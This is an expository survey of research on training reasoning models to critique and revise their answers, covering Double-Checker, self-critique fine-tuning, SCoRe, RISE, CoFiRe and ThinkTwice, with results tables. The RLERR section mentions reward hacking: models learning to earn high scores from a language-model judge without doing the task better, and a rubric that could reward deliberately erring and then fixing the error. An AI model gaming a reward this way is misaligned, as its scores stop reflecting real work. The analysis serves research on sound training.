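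Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Your Own Mistakes*, had more success with reinforcement learning. When their Qwen3-8B model solved a problem on some attempts and failed on others, it rewrote a failed attempt using a successful one as a guide. The rewrite kept the reasoning up to the first mistake, then added a diagnosis and a corrected ending. Training rewarded rewrites that reached the right answer. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy from 52.9% to 62.5% on AIME 2024 and from 28.8% to 31.5% on HMMT 2025, another competition. It made no difference on AIME 2025.

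Another model then classified the answers. The success rate of self-correction attempts was 3.0 to 11.4 points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the test. The share of right answers reached without correction rose more, by 13.5 to 22.3 points, so first-pass reasoning improved here too.

The training method mattered more than the training text. Supervised training on the same kind of rewrites lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 31.7% to 30.6%, while the reinforcement learning version reached 46.7% in the same number of steps. Huang, Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward, which favours corrections that work, whereas supervised training treats every correction alike.

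### Results outside mathematics

In mathematics, a model can check an answer by substituting it back or solving the problem another way. Other subjects offer fewer such checks, and reflection there can be superficial. In a pilot for *ReFlect* (2026), two untrained models reflected as they worked on 60 problems from six kinds of task. The first model changed its answer once, from one wrong answer to another, and the second never did.

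A trained model did better on questions about audio recordings. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) reports on 1,132 cases in which a model trained on reflective reasoning settled on an answer and then wrote something like "Let me listen again". It then fixed 99 wrong answers (a fix rate of 24.3%) and broke 56 right ones (a break rate of 7.7%), which raised accuracy from 64.0% to 67.8%. The gain is about as large as the best ones in mathematics, but these figures cover only the trained model, so they do not show how much of its fix rate came from training.

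*ReflectEvo*, by Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), reports much larger gains. The researchers had small models write reflections on their own wrong answers and try again, then trained them on the reflections that led to right answers. On LogiQA, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, Llama-3-8B went from 30.2% on its first answers to 49.4% on its second. Without training, it reached 36.2% on its second answers.

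The set-up may make this look more like correction than it is. An answer key decided which answers the model would revise, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. The untrained model wrote the first answers and the trained copy wrote only the second, so the improvement may reflect the trained copy being better at LogiQA. Ordinary SFT on LogiQA answers raised first-pass accuracy to 46.6%. Being better at LogiQA would also explain why the best version still reached 50.2% when the untrained model's own verdicts replaced the answer key.

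On MATH, better answering is a less likely explanation, because SFT on answers alone lowered first-answer accuracy from 14.4% to 10.0%. One version of Li and colleagues' training raised second-answer accuracy to 23.6%, which implies a fix rate of 10.7%, compared with 1.9% for the untrained model. The other three versions gained less than a point, so the result depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model to reflect.

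## Supervised training on the whole critique-and-revise sequence

Training on critiques alone, or on traces that contain corrections, did not reliably teach models to revise. A more direct approach is to train one model on the answer, the critique and the revision. OpenAI tried this in 2022, before long-reasoning models existed.

### One model for six tasks

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Paid labellers supplied the training targets, and each model learned six tasks together:

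- write an answer
- say whether an answer has a flaw
- write a critique of an answer
- say whether a critique is valid and helpful
- revise an answer after reading a critique of it
- revise an answer without a critique

In one example, a narrator describes a quiet king who does every job himself and turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". The first summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the revision adds that detail.

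The summary data included 6,235 answers, 15,277 critiques and 14,323 revisions. For half of the revisions, the team removed the critique from the prompt. As in CFT, the flawed answers appeared in the prompt but not in the target. Every critique in the revision prompts came from a person, whereas at test time the model had to revise using its own critiques.

To test revision, the researchers had each model write a summary, critique it and revise it. The model then chose between the two versions using its own estimate of whether each had a flaw. The larger models' revisions clearly beat their first summaries, while the smaller models gained little or nothing. When the researchers always kept the revision instead, the smallest models did exceptionally badly at revising from critiques, which shows that the option to keep the first summary had prevented much of the harm.

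Revising with a critique worked better than revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and kept the one it rated most helpful. This took about as much compute as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best, and worked about as well. Writing eight revisions without any critique and keeping the best may have worked better than either. Critiques may not have helped more because these models were better at detecting a flawed summary than at describing the flaw, so a critique conveyed only part of what the model could detect. On two artificial tasks, addition and reading comprehension, the models were better at critiquing than at detecting flaws, so this gap depends on the task.

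Saunders and colleagues left repeated rounds to future work.

### How Double-Checker trains and runs the loop

*Double-Checker*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, applies the idea to long-reasoning models and runs it for up to three rounds. The team used two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on solutions from R1.

Xu and colleagues first tried prompting alone, asking each model to critique its solutions to AIME 2024 problems and improve them. The smaller model wrote an informative critique in 0% of cases and the larger in 8.5%. Accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.7% for the smaller model and from 72.1% to 72.9% for the larger. They report the same final scores for Tian and colleagues' re-answering prompt, which asks for no critique, so they may have reported one experiment twice.

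To teach the missing skill, they built a set of 1,730 examples. Of these, 861 or so are ordinary worked solutions, which leaves about 870 examples of critique and revision. The team made the second kind in three steps, using DeepSeek-R1 and another large model, Qwen3-235B, as teachers:

1. A teacher answers a question, writing a long reasoning trace and a short summary.
2. A teacher learns whether the answer is right and writes a critique of the summary. The critique has an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict, and must not mention that the teacher knew the verdict in advance.
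3. If the answer was wrong, a teacher revises it using the critique. The team keeps the example only if the revised answer is right.

When the first answer was right, two stock sentences stating that the previous solution is correct replace the revision.

Let Q be the question, T a reasoning trace, S a summary and C a critique, with 0 marking the first answer and 1 the revision. For a worked solution, the loss is

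−log P(T₀, S₀ | Q; θ)

and for a critique example it is

−log P(C₁, T₁, S₁ | Q, S₀; θ)

Training minimises the average loss over all 1,730 examples. The second term differs from the CFT loss because the model also learns to write the revision that follows the critique.

A model trained on this data could learn to predict some verdicts from the type of question, without checking the answer. From three of the four source collections, the team removed every question that DeepSeek-R1 had solved, to balance right and wrong first answers. All the examples with a "correct" verdict therefore come from the fourth, S1.1, which covers several subjects, while the other three consist of hard mathematics.

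In each round, the trained model receives the question and its latest summary, then writes a critique, new reasoning and a new summary. If the verdict is "correct", the loop stops and returns the old answer. If it is "incorrect", the new summary goes into the next round. After the last permitted round, the loop returns the newest answer without checking it. The CFT loop discarded a rejected answer along with its critique and started again from the question, whereas here the model has both in its context when it revises.

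Only the summary passes from one round to the next, because the reasoning is too long. The 7B model's first answers on AIME 2024 averaged 13,500 tokens, and the researchers capped the length at 32,768, so a few rounds of full reasoning could fill the available space. But the model can't find a faulty step if the summary leaves it out.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a problem from AIME 2024. All 900 residents of a town own candy hearts, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. Of these residents, 437 own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three. The task is to find how many own all four. According to the printed critique, the earlier solution tries to reach the answer by simply adding up groups. The critique suggests setting up equations from the known totals, which works. The residents own 2,024 things altogether. Setting aside the people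 with two or three leaves 229 people with 448 things. Each of these people owns either one or all four, so 73 own all four. The trained 7B model found this answer, while the original model repeated its mistake when asked to critique its work.

### Gains by round on AIME

The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 (%), averaged over 16 attempts at each question.

| Model and stage | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
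| Original model, first answer | 56.7 | 72.1 |
| After SFT on the same questions, without critiques | 57.1 | 74.6 |
| Double-Checker, first answer | 57.3 | 77.7 |
| Double-Checker, round 1 | 62.7 | 79.8 |
| Double-Checker, rounds 2 and 3 | up to 66.5 | 79.6–79.8 |

The small model gained ten points, about nine of them from revision, and its first answers hardly changed. The large model gained 7.7 points, with 5.6 from better first answers, 2.1 from the first round of revision, and none from later rounds.

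The large model also had fewer errors left to fix. Before round 1, 42.7% of the small model's answers were wrong. The round raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so its fix rate ρ was at least 12.6%. The large model's fix rate was at least 9.4%. Both rates would be higher if the round also broke some right answers, but Xu and colleagues don't report fixes and breaks separately.

Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the same original models many times and calculated that measuring a model's AIME 2024 score to within one point with 90% confidence takes 116 runs for the 7B model and 76 for the 32B model. With 16 runs, the margins grow to about 2.7 points for the 7B model and 2.2 for the 32B model. The 32B model's first answers therefore probably improved, but their 3.1-point lead over ordinary SFT is borderline.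 Comparisons between rounds are more reliable than these margins suggest, because every round builds on the same first answers.

The model trained by ordinary SFT answered only once, so nobody knows how much it would have gained from three more tries. The original 7B model gained two points from re-answering without any training, so critique training probably accounts for most, but not all, of the small model's nine-point gain.

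Revision took fairly little compute. For the 7B model on AIME 2024, the first answer averaged 13,500 tokens, and the three rounds of revision added 4,600, 3,600 and 3,100, for a total of about 24,900. The later rounds are short partly because the model has learned to write only the stock sentences after approving an answer. These low counts weaken Huang and colleagues' objection that revision should be compared with a majority vote using the same compute. A vote needs at least three full answers, or about 40,000 tokens here, which is more than the first answer and all three rounds used together.

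### Which training data mattered

Xu and colleagues trained further versions of the 7B model on different parts of the data. The first column averages scores on two AIME exams, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and GPQA. The second leaves out GPQA, whose baseline is doubtful for reasons explained below.

| Training data | All five tests (%) | Without GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 58.7 |
| Ordinary SFT on the same questions | 53.9 | 61.4 |
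| Critiques and revisions only | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| Full set without Qwen3's examples | 60.4 | 64.5 |
| Full set | 61.9 | 66.3 |
| Full set plus second-round examples | 61.2 | 65.6 |

Removing the worked solutions lowered the score by 9.1 points, or 5.3 with GPQA excluded, and left the model no better than ordinary SFT. Xu and colleagues believe that the model lost its ability to answer a question directly. This is plausible because every critique example starts from an existing answer, and those that start from a correct one end in stock sentences instead of reasoning. But removing the worked solutions also halved the amount of data, and the team did not report this version's first-pass accuracy, which would have shown whether they are right. With CFT, by contrast, adding worked solutions lowered the score.

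Adding second-round examples did not help. These were fewer than 400 questions that a teacher had solved only after two critiques. The researchers suspect that there were too few, but there may also have been little new to learn from them. A second-round prompt has the same format as a first-round prompt, a question and a summary, and doesn't show that the summary is already a revision. A model trained on one round can therefore run several.

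The main results also use three rounds for the 7B model but only one for the 32B model. Each model did best, or close to it, at that setting. If the team chose these settings after seeing the test scores, the results are slightly too high. More rounds changed the 32B model's AIME score by at most 0.2 points and its GPQA score by at most 1.3.

### The headline figures

According to the abstract, Double-Checker raises accuracy on AIME "from 4.4% to 18.2%". These figures seem to be meant as the smallest and largest gains, since no model in the paper went from one score to the other. On AIME 2025, the 7B model rose from 43.7% to 48.1%, a gain of 4.4 points. The 32B model rose from 54.4% to 68.6%, a gain of 14.2 points, which the text misreports as 18.2. The text also gives average gains of 9.9 points for the 7B model and 11.9 for the 32B model, but the scores in the table work out to 10.8 and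 11.1.

A more serious problem with the GPQA results is that the original 7B model scored 20.7%, which is worse than chance and far below other measurements of the same model. It scored 47.1% in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, and Zhu and colleagues list an official score of 49.1%. Their own runs gave 54.7%, but they always put the right answer first among the choices, which tends to raise scores.

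| GPQA Diamond accuracy (%) | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, as Xu and colleagues measured it | 20.7 | 50.5 |
| Original model, DeepSeek's official score | 49.1 | 62.1 |
| Double-Checker with revision | 44.4 | 66.3 |

The likely cause is the temperature, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.6 for AIME but to 0 for the other tests. At temperature 0, long-reasoning models often repeat the same text until they reach the length limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found such loops in DeepSeek's 1.5B, 7B and 32B models, most often in the smallest and least often in the largest. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), a model from the same family scored 12 to 18 points lower at temperature 0 than when it sampled its answers. The scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models in that study hardly changed.

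Endless repetition would explain why the baseline fell so far, and why it fell further for the 7B model than for the 32B. It would also explain part of the improvement, since training on 1,730 well-formed solutions could teach a model to finish its answers. One round of revision raised the trained 7B model's GPQA score from 33.3% to 43.4%. Some of that gain could come from answers that the model left unfinished at first and completed on its second attempt, as may have happened with the re-answering prompt. Even after three rounds, the trained 7B model scored lower than the original model does in DeepSeek's own evaluation. The 32B model finished 4.2 points above its official score, a much smaller gain than the 15.8 points reported in the paper.

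The MATH-500 result may have the same problem. The 7B model's score rose from 85.6% to 91.0%, but the original model scored 91.9% when Wang, Song and colleagues sampled its answers. The AIME results are more reliable because their baselines are close to those in other studies.

### Self-critique fine-tuning

Double-Checker relies on much stronger models to write its critiques and revisions. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues trained models on critiques they had written themselves, a method they call self-critique fine-tuning (SCFT). (These are not the Wang and colleagues who introduced CFT.)

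The model first answers a question. The researchers then prompt it to critique its answer and, if the answer is wrong, to explain why and give a better solution. The whole response, including any new solution, counts as the critique. They keep an example only if the critique's final answer matches the known one, whether or not the first answer was right. They then fine-tune the model with the CFT loss, but the target now contains a long reasoning trace and ends in an answer, so the model practises revision as well as critique.

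The filter checks the final answer but not the diagnosis, so it accepted one of the printed examples even though the diagnosis is wrong. In the problem, a line from a point A touches a circle at B, and another line from A cuts it at C and D. The area of triangle ABC is 20, and the problem asks for the area of CBD. The model correctly worked out that AC is 4/5 as long as CD, which means that CBD has an area of 25. But it multiplied 20 by 4/5 instead of dividing, and answered 16. In its critique, it solved the problem again, got the correct answer of 25 and noticed the conflict. But it attributed the error to taking the ratio as 4/5 instead of 4:5, which is the same ratio.

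In the example, the model found the error by solving the problem again and comparing the results, rather than by checking the old solution line by line. This suggests that training on such critiques partly teaches the model to solve problems.

To measure how much the critiques add, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on an equal number of its own correct solutions, a method they call self-distillation. The figures are average first-pass accuracy (%) on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, with 16 attempts per question. RLERR, described below, is a second training stage that the researchers ran on only two of the models.

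| Starting model | Original | Self-distillation | SCFT | SCFT, then RLERR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 | – |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.3 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 | – |

SCFT added 3.2 points to the 7B model and 1.7 to the 14B, but almost nothing to the two smallest. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use their own critiques. On AIME 2025, the 7B model rose from 39.4% to 45.4%, compared with 40.2% after self-distillation. On AIME 2024, its first answers scored 60.2%, the same as after training on critiques from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger teacher.

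SCFT used no worked solutions outside the critiques, yet it avoided the damage that occurred when Double-Checker was trained without such solutions. The style of the targets may explain the difference, since an SCFT critique is the model's own text and usually contains a full solution, which keeps it close to what the model writes when it answers a question.

The proportion of right and wrong first answers in the training data seems to matter little. The researchers kept 1,000 critiques that corrected a wrong answer and added between 0 and 3,000 that confirmed a right one. All seven mixtures averaged between 60.2% and 61.7%, with no clear trend. The researchers recommend adding 500 confirmations, which gave the highest average, but adding none gave 60.8%.

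### A reward for good reflection

RLERR stands for reinforcement learning with effective reflection rewards. It starts from the SCFT model and uses about 17,000 competition problems. For each problem, the model writes eight responses, and a stronger model such as GPT-4o gives each a score from 0 to 10 for the quality of its reflection:

- 0 to 2 if the response finds fault with a correct step or approves a wrong one
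- 3 to 5 if it repeats the same logic, or finds an error without fixing it
- 6 to 8 if it finds an error and fixes it
- 9 or 10 if it checks the answer by a different method or finds a much shorter route

The scores feed into GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train R1. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, GRPO compares each response with the others to the same question. If *r* is the score of a response, its advantage is

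(*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. A response that scores 6 therefore becomes more likely when the others average 4 and less likely when they average 8.

This stage raised the 7B model's average from 61.7% to 65.1%. The largest gain was on GPQA Diamond, from 48.7% to 57.0%, even though the training problems were all in mathematics. The 7B model was not compared with one trained by reinforcement learning on right answers alone, so the reward for reflection may not be the cause of these gains.

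The researchers did make that comparison with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. They report that its accuracy on AIME 2024 stalled at 42% to 44% when they rewarded only right answers or only reflection, but peaked near 49% when they rewarded both. In their main results, though, the finished model scores only 44.2% on the same test, so the peak may be due to noise. The printed objective adds to the uncertainty because it includes only the judge's score, not the reward for right answers.

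Using a language model as the judge is also risky. DeepSeek's researchers avoided such judges for reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, they had seen models learn to earn high scores without doing the task better. This scale could be exploited too, since it has no score for a fully correct response without reflection and could reward a model for making a mistake and then fixing it. The judge must also check the mathematics itself, and GPT-4o scored only 13.3% on AIME 2024 in Wan and colleagues' test, far below the 7B model it might be judging. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but with a gap this large the judge will probably miss errors.

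To show that reflection improved, Wang, Song and colleagues count the phrases that signal it and report the share that occur in correct answers, which they call the effective reflection ratio. For the 7B model on AIME 2024, the ratio rose from 0.26 to 0.38 after SCFT and then to 0.50 after RLERR. This is a poor measure of whether reflection works, because a phrase counts as effective whenever the final answer is correct, even if the reflection did nothing. The ratio therefore rises when a model simply solves more problems.

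The effect of accuracy can be separated from the ratio, though. The original 7B model got 55.6% of its answers right, so a ratio of 0.26 implies that its average wrong answer had about 3.6 times as many reflection phrases as its average right one. This fell to about 2.5 times after SCFT and about 1.7 after RLERR. The model's reflection did change, but the ratio can't show whether it used fewer reflection phrases in wrong answers or more in right ones.

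One printed example fits the first reading, since training kept the model from abandoning a correct answer rather than helping it correct a wrong one. The answer to the problem, from AIME 2024, is 211. The original 7B model reached this answer, expressed doubt about it, and switched to 5 after 32,225 tokens. The trained model also reached 211 and noted that it looked too large, but rechecked its reasoning and kept the answer, using 14,556 tokens.

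### One round on another model's answers

The main results for SCFT and RLERR all measure first-pass accuracy. The only test of revision used answers from a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which got 7 of the 30 questions on AIME 2024 right (23.3%). Each version of the 7B model then critiqued and revised these answers once. The last column gives each version's accuracy when it solves the problems itself.

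| Reviser | Fixed, out of 23 | Broken, out of 7 | Accuracy after revision (%) | Accuracy on its own (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 2 | 20.0 | 55.6 |
| SCFT | 4 | 1 | 33.3 | 60.2 |
| Training on critiques from R1 | 6 | 1 | 40.0 | 60.2 |
| SCFT, then RLERR | 9 | 1 | 50.0 | 63.1 |

Training raised the fix rate from 4% to 17% with SCFT and 39% with RLERR. The break rate fell from two answers in seven to one, which is too small a change to mean much. Critiques from R1 also led to better revisions than the model's own critiques, although the two kinds of training had produced equal first-pass scores on this test.

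Yet every version would have done better by ignoring the answer it was given and solving the problem itself. The original model can solve more than half of these problems, but it got only a fifth right when asked to correct another model's work. After RLERR, the gap was still 13 points. The other model's mistakes may have misled it, or it may have reasoned less thoroughly when asked for a critique than when asked for a solution. In either case, much of the improvement could come from learning to solve the problem again when asked for a critique, as the model did with the triangle problem.

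The test is also weak evidence of how these models would revise their own answers. A model that solves 60% of the problems can fix many of a weaker model's errors just by being better at mathematics. It has no such advantage when revising its own answers, and its errors there are on the problems that are hardest for it.

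## Reinforcement learning that rewards correction

### Why recorded corrections don't transfer

A model can get better at correcting another model's mistakes without getting better at correcting its own. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro on pairs of wrong and right programs, training it to write the right one after seeing the wrong one. Its success rate at repairing another model's faulty programs rose from 47.3% to 59.8%, but it got worse at revising its own. Before the fine-tuning, revision raised its accuracy on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, from 53.7% to 56.7%. Afterward, revision lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

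One reason is that the recorded mistakes come from the model as it was before training, and training changes which mistakes it makes. In an experiment on MATH, Kumar and colleagues found that as training went on, the model corrected more of a fixed set of old first answers but fewer of its current ones.

The other reason is that a model can do well on the training data without learning to correct anything. On problems it has learned, a model that writes its best first answer and then repeats it scores as well as one that finds and repairs errors. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

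Both problems appear in their results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems. The paper reports fixes and breaks as shares of all problems, and the table converts them to ρ and δ. All figures are percentages.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | ρ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| SFT on the model's successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
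| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

Training only on the model's own successful corrections raised the break rate, which may also have happened to Tian and colleagues' re-answering model. Adding examples that started from right answers prevented this increase. Training on wrong answers paired with right ones lowered the break rate even without those examples. When they were added to the paired training, the model no longer fixed or broke any answers.

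In reinforcement learning, the model trains on attempts it has just made, so it learns from its current mistakes. This doesn't prevent collapse by itself. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow, and the model changed its answer less and less often.

### SCoRe

The paper's own method, SCoRe, is designed to remove the incentive for collapse. The model answers a question, receives a fixed instruction that begins "There might be an error in the solution above", and answers again. The instruction is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong, and the method uses no written critique.

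In one example, n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7. The model reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and incorrectly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt it replaced the 8 with 1, got 24, and gave the right answer, 3.

Training has two stages:

1. The reward depends on the second answer alone, and a penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those of the original model. Since the first answers can hardly change, the model can only earn more by revising better.
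2. Both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus for improvement.

Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. In the second stage, the second answer earns

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, it earns 3 for fixing an error, 1 for leaving a right answer right, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong, and −2 for breaking a right one.

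The abstract reports that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points, from an 11.2-point drop in accuracy between first and second answers to a 4.4-point rise. Most of this improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Across the 500 problems, the untrained model corrected 23 wrong answers and made 79 correct ones wrong, while the SCoRe model corrected 29 and made 7 wrong.

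SCoRe also raised first-answer accuracy by 7.4 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on first answers alone did slightly better, reaching 61.8%. SCoRe's final accuracy is 2.6 points higher than that, or 13 problems, but it requires two answers per problem. Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with voting, using 32 solutions per problem in each case. A majority vote over independent answers added 7.4 points, and a vote over 16 answers, each revised once, added 10.5.

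On HumanEval, the gain was all in revision. First answers scored 52.4%, slightly below the untrained model's 53.7%, and second answers scored 64.6%.

Both stages seem to matter. Without the first stage, the gain from revision on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6, though each difference is only about ten problems. The team tested only one round, citing infrastructural reasons. The results are dated, since Google has long since replaced both Gemini models, but later methods still build on the diagnosis.

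### RISE and training over several turns

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, had already trained models to revise more than once. Their method, RISE, is closer to supervised training weighted by reward than to full reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times. After each attempt, the researchers use a fixed prompt to tell it that the answer is incorrect, whether or not it is, and to ask it to try again. For each attempt, they obtain a better next answer, either from a stronger model or by taking the best of 16 samples from the model itself. They then train the model on these answers, giving more weight to those with a higher reward. Like SCoRe, RISE uses no written critique.

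At test time, the model answers once and then revises four times, and the final answer is a majority vote over all five answers. The table compares this with a majority vote over five independent first answers. The figures are percentages on GSM8K.

| Model | First answer | Vote over five successive answers | Vote over five independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, after preliminary SFT | 32.9 | 39.2 | 45.4 |
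| The same, after RISE with a stronger teacher | 37.3 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 33.7 | 39.0 | 49.4 |
| The same, after RISE with a stronger teacher | 35.3 | 59.2 | 50.6 |
| The same, after RISE on its own answers | 36.8 | 39.5 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 45.3 | 52.5 | 69.7 |
| The same, after RISE on its own answers | 65.6 | 73.8 | 80.7 |

With a stronger teacher, RISE mainly improved revision, and successive answers overtook independent ones. Without a teacher, independent answers stayed ahead. Llama 3's first answers rose by 20.3 points, but the gain from four more attempts went only from 7.2 points to 8.2, so nearly all the improvement was in the first answers. Mistral's gain even shrank, from 5.3 points to 2.7. (The paper prints 6.6, which doesn't match its own scores.)

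Voting makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from correction. A revision that breaks a right answer does not lower the score if the other attempts outvote it, so these scores do not show how often revision fixes a wrong answer or breaks a right one. The skill also seems to depend on the procedure the model practised. When Qu and colleagues ran the trained Llama 2 model with Self-Refine's prompts for three turns, its accuracy fell from 37.3% to 33.3%.

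### What a right first answer is worth

SCoRe and RISE both try to reward a model for improving its answer through revision. This reward can also weaken the model's incentive to answer correctly the first time.

Suppose the reward depends only on the final answer. With first-pass accuracy *a*, fix rate ρ and break rate δ, the expected reward is

*a*(1 − δ) + (1 − *a*)ρ = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)*a*

If ρ and δ stay the same, raising *a* by one point raises the expected reward by only 1 − ρ − δ points, so the better a model is at fixing its errors, the less reward it gains from improving its first answers. For example, if ρ = 0.30 and δ = 0.05, and the model learns to answer 100 more questions correctly at the first attempt, only 65 more final answers are right, because revision would have fixed 30 of them anyway and will now break 5.

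Rewarding improvement alone would be worse, because the model would get more reward if its first answer were wrong. The expected improvement from one round is the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)ρ − *a*δ, which falls as *a* rises. For the same reason, a researcher who picks the model with the largest gain from revision favours models with weak first answers. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive both results in *Confident First, Reflective Second* and note that SCoRe avoids the simplest form of the problem by giving each answer its own credit.

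This matters more the better the model revises. At SCoRe's rates on MATH, a right first answer is worth 0.83 of its full value, and at its rates on HumanEval, 0.62. For models that fix only a few per cent of their errors, the discount is negligible on average. But it may be larger on the questions that matter most, those a model is about to learn to solve, because it can probably also correct its answers to them most easily.

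### A test on questions about videos

Lin and colleagues tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about videos. The model receives a low-resolution preview, retrieves up to eight sharper frames, and gives a first answer. It then writes a short assessment of that answer and chooses whether to keep it, look at the same frames again, or retrieve new ones. Finally, it confirms the answer or revises it once. Up to three rounds of retrieval can come before this last step.

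Revision is easier with video than in mathematics because the model can get new evidence. In one video, the first frames showed two mugshots, and the model based its answer on those. It then retrieved frames showing a third mugshot and corrected itself. The model fixed about 26% of its wrong answers when it retrieved new frames, compared with 6% when it only looked again at the old ones.

All the trained models started from the same supervised model. One version then learned from an outcome reward, plus a bonus for fixing an error, applied to everything the model wrote. The other used CoFiRe, Lin and colleagues' remedy. Each cell gives the percentage of first answers that were correct, then the percentage of final answers that were correct.

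| Training | Video-MME | MLVU | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 60.4, 60.1 | 65.9, 65.5 | 58.3, 57.6 |
| Then outcome reward with bonus | 60.3, 60.8 | 65.9, 67.8 | 57.9, 61.2 |
| Then CoFiRe | 64.2, 64.5 | 69.9, 71.2 | 62.3, 65.2 |

The outcome reward improved revision on all three tests but left first answers unchanged. Lin and colleagues call this "confidence erosion", which is too strong a name because first answers did not get worse. Compared with the outcome reward, CoFiRe raised first answers by an average of 4.1 points and final answers by 3.7. Its advantage came entirely from better first answers, since its gain from revision was slightly smaller than the outcome reward's.

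CoFiRe has four main parts:

- The first answer earns a reward only for its own correctness. If first-pass accuracy falls too far below a reference model's, this reward gets more weight.
- Revision earns +1 for fixing an answer, −1.5 for breaking one, and −0.2 for swapping one wrong answer for another.
- Extra supervised training reinforces answers that the original model already got right.
- When the update that improves revision conflicts with the update that improves first answers, the method removes the conflicting part.

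Lin and colleagues added these parts one at a time and measured accuracy on Video-MME. Giving the first answer separate credit, which directly addresses the discount, raised first-pass accuracy by only 0.7 points, out of a total gain of 3.9. The extra supervised training added 1.3 points, and removing conflicts added 1.2. The smaller gains could be due to chance, because Lin and colleagues trained each version only once and 0.7 points is about 19 of the test's 2,700 questions.

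The formula predicts a small contribution for this model. The CoFiRe model retrieved new frames for 424 of the questions, fixing 56 answers and breaking 47. It therefore fixed roughly 6% of all its wrong first answers and broke roughly 3% of all its right ones, so a right first answer keeps about nine tenths of its value. The model trained on the outcome reward retrieved about as often and fixed a similar share of its errors. The rates during training may have been higher, and the bonus for fixes adds to the discount, but the discount alone probably doesn't explain why first answers failed to improve at all. Lin and colleagues' other explanation, that learning to revise interferes with learning to answer because both use the same parameters, fits their results better. A comparison with a model trained by reinforcement learning on first answers alone would be useful, but it is missing.

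The 47 broken answers also show the limits of penalising breaks. In one case, the question asked how far the main character of a video had travelled. The model correctly answered 3,224 miles, then retrieved a map that gave the length of the railway network in 1916 as 254,000 miles. It switched to that number, which was also one of the options. Raising the penalty for a break from 1.5 to 2 cut retrieval by a third and lowered final accuracy.

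### ThinkTwice

*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the discount more simply by training the two skills in separate steps. In the first step, the model attempts each problem eight times, and GRPO rewards the right answers. In the second, the researchers pick one of the eight attempts at random and ask the model to review it step by step, point out any mistakes and give a refined solution. The model writes eight refinements, and GRPO again rewards the right ones. The first answer is only an input to the second step, so it gets no reward if the model later repairs it. The model writes its critique as part of the refinement, but the reward depends only on whether the refined answer is right.

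The paper reports pass@4, the probability that at least one of four sampled answers is right, which is higher than first-pass accuracy. Each pair of columns shows pass@4 (%) before and after one round of refinement. The AIME set contains 90 problems from three years of the exam. DAPO is an improved version of GRPO.

| Model and training | AIME, first | AIME, refined | Five tests, first | Five tests, refined |
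|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29.2 | 45.3 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 39.1 | 48.9 | 62.2 | 67.4 |
| DAPO | 42.5 | 49.9 | 64.5 | 69.0 |
| ThinkTwice | 44.1 | 60.4 | 65.6 | 71.9 |
| OLMo3-7B, untrained | 32.8 | 39.3 | 58.7 | 63.4 |
| GRPO | 39.4 | 46.0 | 62.5 | 66.1 |
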